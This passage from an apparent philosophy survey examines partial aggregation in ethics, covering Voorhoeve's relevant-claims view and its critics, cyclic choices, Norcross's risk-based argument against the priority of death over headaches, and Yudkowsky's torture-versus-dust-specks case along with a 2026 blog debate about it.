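Voorhoeve decides which claims are "strong enough" by asking what a person may do for herself. Suppose I face paraplegia, a stranger faces death, and I can prevent only one. Saving the stranger would be admirable, but I may save myself, so a claim against paraplegia is relevant to a claim against death. But even if I give my own interests as much extra weight as morality allows, I may not cure my own headache and let the stranger die, so a headache is irrelevant.

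John Halstead objects that this is an ad hoc compromise between aggregation and its opposite. The test also involves considering each headache sufferer separately, so it seems to presuppose the one-to-one comparison it is meant to support. Voorhoeve replies that he takes it as given that such comparisons matter, and uses the test to identify the cases in which overriding them would be worst. He also thinks that judgments about cases and a principle that explains them can support each other. This method is reasonable, but it won't persuade Norcross, who thinks our reluctance to trade a life for headaches is one of the judgments we should revise.

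The reluctance is certainly common. Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, mostly philosophy students at the London School of Economics and members of a philosophy mailing list. It asked whether there is any number of people whom one should spare paraplegia rather than save one young adult's life, and then asked the same about a mild headache lasting a day. The answers were:

| | Headaches: yes | Headaches: no |
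|---|---|---|
| Paraplegia: yes | 4.1% | 63.9% |
| Paraplegia: no | 0.8% | 31.2% |

Of the theories Voorhoeve compares, only ARC fits the answers of the 63.9%. He warns that the sample is not representative even of philosophers, since people interested in aggregation were probably more likely to reply. The questions were also about what one should do, so a respondent could answer "yes" and "no" and still agree with Norcross about which outcome is worse.

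People's behaviour is less clear than their stated views. Daniel Hausman notes that every public health system treats minor ailments while some patients die for lack of resources, and the public doesn't seem to mind. Voorhoeve answers that an untreated cold occasionally becomes a dangerous lung infection, and that citizens may pay more into a system that covers common complaints, in which case treating them takes nothing from the dying. Minor and lifesaving treatments did compete in Oregon's Medicaid programme in 1990, and the public protested when officials ranked tooth capping above treatment for appendicitis on grounds of cost-effectiveness.

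ARC may not apply to most health budgets. In *On Limited Aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) imagines a hospital trust with $1 million, two patients who need $500,000 operations, and a billion people who need headache pills at a tenth of a cent each. The trust can't help everyone, but it can satisfy any two claims together, so no two claims compete under clause 2.

### Three groups

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest claim competing with it. Group A is one person with a claim of strength 100, group B is ten people with claims of 20 each, and group C is a hundred people with claims of 4 each. The rescuer can save only one group.

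| Groups available | Total of relevant claims | Save |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A 100, B 200 | B |
| B and C | B 200, C 400 | C |
| A and C | A 100, C 0 | A |
| A, B and C | A 100, B 200, C 0 | B |

The pairwise choices form a cycle, with B chosen over A, C over B, and A over C. Partial aggregation resists a chain like Norcross's S in this way, by letting the greater number win at each short step but not when the first and last options are compared directly. It can keep "better than" transitive, because the cycle concerns what we ought to choose. Tomlin, otherwise a critic, thinks nobody should expect "ought to be chosen over" to be transitive.

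The last row of the table is odder. With all three groups present, the rescuer should save B. If A is absent, she should save C, even though she wasn't going to save A anyway. Norcross, Parfit and Halstead all think this discredits the view. If she doesn't know whether A is there, she has to find out, although she won't save A in either case. Letting the person in A die while insisting on saving B rather than C is also a strange way to respect that person.

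Voorhoeve replies with a case about a spare room. You may decline to house an asylum seeker for several months because you would lose your privacy. Then an old acquaintance asks to stay, and you once promised him that he could. You may break that promise to take in the asylum seeker, but not merely to live alone. Since you must now lose your privacy either way, you would rather do the greater good and take in the asylum seeker. The acquaintance's request changes what you do although he never gets the room. Similarly, the person in A rules out saving C even if she is not saved herself.

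The example shows that such patterns can make sense, but the comparison is imperfect because the promise rules out a selfish option. In the three-group case, the excluded option is helping a hundred other people, who lose out because of someone who gains nothing from it. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, also argues that Voorhoeve's defence of cyclic choice fails.

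Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, finds the defence against inconsistency convincing but thinks ARC gives the wrong answer in another case. Suppose we can save one person from death, or a thousand from serious injury, or 999 from serious injury and a million from headaches. Headaches are relevant to serious injuries but not to death, and a thousand headaches outweigh one injury. The third option beats each of the others in a direct comparison. But when all three are available, the dying person makes the headaches irrelevant, and under ARC we should choose the second option. A million people then keep their headaches to prevent a single injury, because of someone we won't save. Mann proposes that headaches can count against one alternative and not against another. This gives the right answer here, but she needs a further rule for true cycles, in which every option loses to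 another.

### Mixed groups

In most of the cases so far, everyone in a group has had the same claim. Tomlin noticed that clause 4 is ambiguous when claims within a group differ. We might compare a claim with the strongest claim on the *other* side or on *either* side.

On the second reading, with the numbers above, the rescuer should save C when only B and C are available. But if the person with the claim of 100 is in the same boat as C, her presence makes the claims of 4 irrelevant. Adding a dying person therefore makes the group less worth saving. Its total falls from 400 to 100, and the rescuer should turn round and save B.

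On the first reading, equal claims can count on one side and not on the other. Suppose ten severe impairments only just outweigh a death, and mild impairments are relevant to severe ones but not to death. Add one person with a mild impairment to the dying person's side and a billion to the other. The one person's claim counts because it competes only with impairments, but the billion claims don't count because they compete with a death. So the single mild impairment may be enough to favour saving the dying person.

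Tomlin was prepared to accept partial aggregation of this kind until he found these cases. Mann replies to him in *The relevance view* and defends the first reading. Mann (2026) develops the view further in a doctoral thesis.

Steuwer's *Hybrid Balance Relevant Claims* starts with the strongest claims instead of deciding at the outset which claims count. We balance these against claims on the other side that are relevant to them, then work downwards. Any claims left unbalanced determine what we should do. A person with a strong claim can also veto the counting of claims irrelevant to hers, but only if counting them would prevent her rescue. The dying person in the boat has no reason to veto the claims of the hundred people beside her, since they support her side, so the boat doesn't turn round. In the other case she vetoes all the claims of mild impairment, including the one on her own side.

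One problem with the veto is that adding the same harm to both sides can reverse the verdict. Suppose ten moderate harms balance one severe harm, and ten mild harms balance one moderate harm. One severe and eleven mild harms then outweigh eleven moderate ones. If one severe harm is added to each side, the result reverses, because the side with the moderate harms now includes someone who can veto the mild harms. Steuwer accepts this on the ground that we owe this new person a justification that doesn't mention mild harms, but the reversal still looks rather like the behaviour that bothered Tomlin.

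Joe Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) poses a dilemma for partial aggregation. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (Hart 2024) restates it with hospital wards. Ward A has one dying patient, and ward B has a thousand people who are each about to lose a finger. Partial aggregation treats lost fingers as irrelevant when a life is at stake, so we help ward A. Then a hundred people who are each about to lose a limb arrive in ward A, and five more arrive in ward B. Lost limbs are relevant to a death, and four of them match one death. If we begin with the strongest claim, the five limbs in ward B outweigh the death in ward A, and the thousand fingers then outweigh the hundred limbs. We now help ward B, even though ward A received far more of the new patients.

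Hart agrees that this would be devastating but thinks it can be avoided. Hart proposes matching each claim with the relevant claims closest to it in strength. This pairs the five limbs with limbs in ward A, leaving nothing to outweigh the death. Steuwer's veto on fingers gives the same answer here, though Hart maintains that Steuwer's view faces a version of the problem in other cases.

The other side of the dilemma concerns combining groups. Taken separately, five limbs outweigh a death, and a thousand fingers outweigh a hundred paraplegias. But if the death and the paraplegias are in one ward and the limbs and fingers are in another, the first ward wins under Hart's rule, because the paraplegias match the limbs, the death remains unmatched, and the fingers become irrelevant. Steuwer and Hart both accept that every version of partial aggregation allows reversals like this. They reply that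 combining groups changes which claims compete, so we shouldn't expect the separate verdicts to carry over.

Horton tries to make the reversal look absurd with an example in which you have one pair of buttons on your left and another on your right. Each button saves one group, and you may press one in each pair. If your arms are too short to press both sides at once, you face two choices and should save the two winners. If your arms are slightly longer, you face one choice and may save the losers. Hart answers that what matters is whether pressing a button on one side limits what you can press on the other, not how far you can reach. In Horton's example it doesn't, so there are two decisions however long your arms are.

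That deals with the arms case, but defenders of partial aggregation still have to say when several decisions should count as one. For example, a hospital's spending this month nearly always limits what it can do next month. Horton has since raised a related objection that uses risk and sequences of decisions. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, argues that the objection doesn't depend on risk, and that partial aggregation really conflicts with certain principles about choice over time, which Wu rejects.

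## What do small risks and dust specks add?

S needs a long list of comparisons, and a critic has to deny only one of them. In 1998 Norcross published an argument that needs just two. Its target is *Worse*, the claim that one premature death is worse than any number of people suffering moderate headaches for 24 hours, other things being equal. (These headaches are stronger and longer than the ones in Less, but the idea is the same.) The premises are:

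- *Risk*: one death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
- *Many headaches*: five million people each running that risk is better than five million people each having a moderate headache for 24 hours.

One death is better than the risks, and the risks are better than the headaches. By transitivity, one death is better than five million headaches, so Worse is false. Norcross thinks most people accept both premises, whether or not they are consequentialists.

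### One death or five million risks

The expected number of deaths is 5,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 5. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^5,000,000, which is about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. The chance that exactly one person dies is about 3.4%, so the chance that at least two die is about 96%, which is why Risk looks safe.

The risks don't have to be independent. Suppose a single event would kill either all five million people or none. The expected number of deaths is still five, but there is only a one-in-a-million chance that anyone dies, and some people would prefer that to one person's certain death. Or suppose a lottery picks exactly five of the five million to die. Each person's risk is still one in a million, but Risk now amounts to the claim that one death is better than five.

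The lottery version makes Risk almost undeniable, but it makes the other premise, Many headaches, much less plausible. That premise now implies that five deaths are better than five million headaches, and nobody who believes Worse would agree to that if asked directly. Many headaches is appealing because of what each person would choose for herself. People with bad headaches drive across town for painkillers, although driving carries a small risk of death. If the trade is sensible for each of the five million, it may seem good for the whole group.

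### Before and after the draw

Whether that follows depends on when we assess the trade. If we judge it *ex ante*, by each person's prospects beforehand, the risks are better than the headaches because everyone prefers the risk. But if we judge it *ex post*, by what actually happens to people, about five of them will probably die so that the others can avoid a headache, and having had good prospects is little comfort to those five.

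Partial aggregation comes in both versions, and each blocks Norcross's argument at a different premise. (Strictly, partial aggregation concerns what we should do, so its defenders could accept both premises as claims about value and still refuse to act on them.)

On the ex ante version, the strength of a claim depends on how likely and how bad the harm would be. Many headaches is true on this version. But since each person would rather run the risk than have the headache, her claim to avoid the risk must be weaker than her claim to avoid the headache. If a headache is too trivial to count against a death, so is the risk. A rescuer who can either save one person from certain death or protect five million from the risk should therefore save the one, which contradicts Risk.

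The ex post version gives the opposite answers. It counts the probable deaths among the five million as deaths, so it accepts Risk and rejects Many headaches.

The ex ante rescuer will almost certainly let more people die than she saves. Her decision also depends oddly on what she knows. Suppose someone has already drawn the names of the five who will die and sealed them in an envelope. While it is sealed, each of the five million has only a tiny risk as far as the rescuer knows, so she should save the one. If she opens it, five people have claims against certain death, and she should save them instead. She knows beforehand that any list would change her mind, but she has to save the one unless she reads it. Her position is uncomfortably close to that of the governor in Norcross's earlier story, who made sure nobody could find out who his victims were.

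The ex post version has a different problem. Imagine a pill that cures a day-long headache but kills one patient in a million. A doctor with one patient may prescribe it, since only that patient's interests are at stake and she is better off taking the risk. A health minister who gives it to five million people will almost certainly cause a death, so the ex post version forbids this policy. But five million doctors with one patient each would cause just as many deaths. A defender of the ex post version must therefore accept either that each doctor acts wrongly or that the doctors may separately do what the minister may not.

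A defender can say that the minister should offer the pill and let people decide. That is a good answer for pills, but not for risks that people can't easily refuse, such as the risk fast roads pose to pedestrians.

Consequentialists who believe Worse face a related difficulty because they must rank gambles as well as outcomes. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) argues that theories which give some reasons infinitely more weight than others risk being irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. The headache case can illustrate all three problems. If death outweighs any number of headaches only when it is certain, the view hardly ever applies, since hardly anything is certain. If *any* chance of death outweighs them, nobody should risk driving to the pharmacy for a painkiller. If only chances above some threshold do, many acts can each stay below the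 threshold while their combined risk is far above it.

### Torture and dust specks

The best-known recent case of this kind involves torture rather than death. In *Torture vs. Dust Specks*, published on 30 October 2007, the rationality writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asked readers whether they would prefer that one person be tortured for 50 years or that 3^^^3 people each get a speck of dust in the eye.

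The arrows are a notation that Donald Knuth devised for very large numbers. One arrow means an ordinary power, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows mean a tower of powers:

3^^3 = 3^(3^3) = 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987

Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3^^^3 = 3^^(3^^3), which is a tower of 3s with 7,625,597,484,987 levels. A tower with only four levels equals a number with more than 3.6 trillion digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits.

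Each speck irritates the eye for a fraction of a second, barely long enough for the person to notice before she blinks. It has no further effects, such as causing a car crash. The torture victim has no hope or rest, and the person choosing will suffer neither the torture nor a speck. In the discussion below *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”* (2008), Yudkowsky explains that he deliberately left death out of the example because someone would otherwise have pointed out a small chance that the victim could have lived forever. He adds that no consequence within the known physical universe could outweigh 3^^^3 of anything noticeable.

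Yudkowsky would choose the torture. His own chain argument uses a smaller number, a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of a googol, where a googol is 10¹⁰⁰. It is surely better for one person to be tortured for 50 years than for a googol people to be tortured for one second less than 50 years each. It is also better for a googol people to suffer very slightly less than 50 years of torture than for a googol squared to suffer slightly less again. The number of people can be multiplied by a googol about 10⁹⁸ times before it reaches a googolplex, and by then each person's discomfort can be down to a single speck. Someone who accepts every step but still prefers the specks to the torture has circular preferences. Yudkowsky compares her to a driver circling between San Jose, San Francisco and Oakland, who may enjoy the drive but isn't getting anywhere.

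This has the same structure as S and can be answered in the same ways, except that someone who thinks *death* is in a class of its own can't use that belief here. The harms are also more alike. Fifty years contain about 1.6 billion seconds, so each step can shorten the torture by the same amount, without the ever-smaller steps that Broome warned about. (Reducing torture to a speck also requires steps in intensity, and a critic can still look for a break there.) A critic can also still use Dorsey's threshold, since 50 years of torture would ruin anyone's life projects and a speck wouldn't.

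Many readers said that a speck is so slight that it counts for nothing, and any number times zero is zero. The case stipulates that people notice the speck and that it is bad, but a reader may reasonably doubt that anything so slight has to be bad. This doubt doesn't matter much, because anyone who would pay a penny to spare all 3^^^3 people their specks already thinks the specks are worse than nothing, and a reader who is indifferent can replace the speck with a stubbed toe. Most people who chose the specks over the torture would probably choose the stubbed toes too, so their reason can't be that the smaller harm is no harm. Norcross's day-long headaches avoid this dispute.

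Yudkowsky argues that people choose the specks mainly because their feelings don't grow in proportion to the numbers involved. He cites research in which people would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than to protect one. In another study, people gave much more to treat one sick child than to treat eight, although the total cost was the same. If we can't feel the difference between one child and eight, our feelings are a poor guide to how bad 3^^^3 specks would be.

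This is a good reason to distrust a mental picture of the specks, but a weaker reason to reject the belief that *no* number of specks is as bad as torture. Someone may hold that belief because of what a speck is like, without picturing any number. The steps of Yudkowsky's chain also involve numbers that nobody can imagine. Norcross's 1998 argument is stronger in this respect because it requires only five million people, fewer than live in Norway.

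In *revisiting torture vs dust specks*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant preferred the specks because anyone who could save a stranger from 50 years of torture by accepting a speck ought to do so. This resembles Kamm's argument about sore throats and leaves the same gap. When another participant asked about torturing 100 people for 49 years instead of one person for 50, the first leaned towards torturing the one person but had no principle for drawing the line.

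The same discussion contains a version of the risk argument. Suppose that instead of a speck, each of the 3^^^3 people gets a 1,000 in 3^^^3 chance of 50 years of torture, and that a random draw selects exactly 1,000 victims. Each person's chance of torture is negligible and surely better than the speck. If the specks are worse than those 1,000 tortures, and 1,000 tortures are worse than one, then the specks are worse than one torture. A person who judges ex post will reject this argument at the same step where she rejected Many headaches, the move from what is better for each person to what is better for everyone.

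### The exchange of March 2026

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) revived the case and defended Yudkowsky's answer in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*. The post's chain argument relies on transitivity and on *Replacement*, the claim that things get worse if some suffering becomes slightly less intense but affects 100,000 times as many people.

The post then challenges anyone who rejects Replacement. Suppose someone thinks that one ten-minute pain of a certain intensity is worse than any number of slightly milder ten-minute pains. Shortening the original pain by one second, but giving it to 100,000 times as many people at the same intensity, seems to make things worse. After 599 such steps, 10²⁹⁹⁵ people are in pain for one second each. Replacing each of those one-second pains with a ten-minute pain of the slightly lower intensity seems to make things worse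 again. If each change is for the worse, transitivity implies that enough of the milder pains are worse than the original one, which contradicts the view we started with.

So the critic has to deny something else too. She could deny that ten minutes of pain is worse for a person than one second of barely more intense pain, but this denial is very hard to believe. Someone who doubts that harms to different people add up could more easily reject one of the 599 shortening steps, since each step multiplies the number of people.

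Two days later, *Comments on Torture vs. Dust Specks* replied to readers. Avi Parrack had compared the chain to warming a thimble of water very slightly at each step while adding 100,000 times as many molecules. Each step seems to leave more water in the thimble, but eventually it all boils away. Bentham's Bulldog answers that water boils because heat sets off a physical process, and that no such process occurs when one pain is slightly worse than another. Another reader proposed one: a speck triggers only the nerve fibres for touch, while torture triggers those for pain and the brain's "agony circuits". But a stubbed toe triggers pain fibres too, so the boundary between touch and pain fibres can't explain why no number of stubbed toes would be as bad as torture.

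Bentham's Bulldog also adapts Huemer's argument about risk. Sparing everyone on Earth a stubbed toe looks better than a one in *N* chance of sparing one person torture, where *N* is Rayo's number, which is vastly larger than even 3^^^3. Suppose that *N* distant galaxies, none of which can affect any other, each face this choice. If sparing the toes is better in each galaxy regardless of what happens elsewhere, it is better to do so in every galaxy. But that means accepting *N* independent one in *N* chances of torture in order to prevent a vast number of stubbed toes.

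The follow-up describes a torture somewhere as virtually guaranteed, but with *N* independent chances of one in *N*, the probability of at least one torture is about 63%. Five times as many galaxies would easily fix this by raising the probability to 99.3%, as in Norcross's example. The more serious question is whether a choice that is better in every galaxy must be better overall. A critic who judges ex post denied much the same thing about the five million doctors. It is harder to deny here, because she would have to say that the right choice on Earth depends on lotteries in places that Earth can't affect.

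Elliott Thornley offered a simpler version in a comment that the follow-up quotes. He regards all these risk arguments as descendants of the work of John Harsanyi, an economist who defended utilitarianism by asking what people would choose if they didn't know who they would be. Behind such a veil of ignorance, the choice is between a certain speck for everyone and a tiny risk of torture for everyone. If the risk is small enough, everyone has the better prospect with the risk. (As quoted, Thornley says that everyone would be better off with the specks, evidently a slip.)

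If torture is *T* times as bad for a person as a speck, and one of *n* people will be tortured, a 1/*n* risk of torture is better for each of them than a certain speck whenever *n* is greater than *T*. The argument requires *T* to be finite, so that a person would accept some chance of torture to avoid a speck. It also requires the veil. In Yudkowsky's case, one particular person will certainly be tortured, and she can object that nobody gave her the favourable odds. Norcross needs Risk to get from an actual victim to a shared gamble, and a person who judges ex ante can reject the veil for the same reason that she rejects Risk.

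Ibrahim Dagher instead defends *bounded aggregation*, the view that pains of a given intensity can only be so bad in total, however many there are. He still gives the additive view a probability of about 0.4, and thinks risk raises the most worrying objection to his own view. In reply, he imagines entering a world where Rayo's number of people get dust specks and one person is tortured, without knowing which of them he will be. He doesn't think he would prefer this to getting a slightly worse speck for certain.

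Few people live as if they agreed with him. Bentham's Bulldog points out that if even the tiniest chance of torture is worse than a mild pain, it presumably also outweighs a mild pleasure, so getting ice cream would be bad for you if it slightly raised your chance of being tortured. An unsigned comment on the follow-up replies that equally remote chances of great joy may cancel out remote chances of torture. That could be true of wild possibilities, such as a torture device appearing out of thin air. It is much less plausible for a trip to the ice-cream shop, where no obvious chance of great joy offsets the known risk of a terrible crash.

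Bounded aggregation has another problem if it applies to torture as well as to specks. If enough people elsewhere were already being tortured, torturing many more on Earth would add less badness than the first dust speck did. Dagher could avoid this by limiting only the total badness of minor harms, but then he would have to say how bad a pain must be before each additional victim adds as much badness as the one before.
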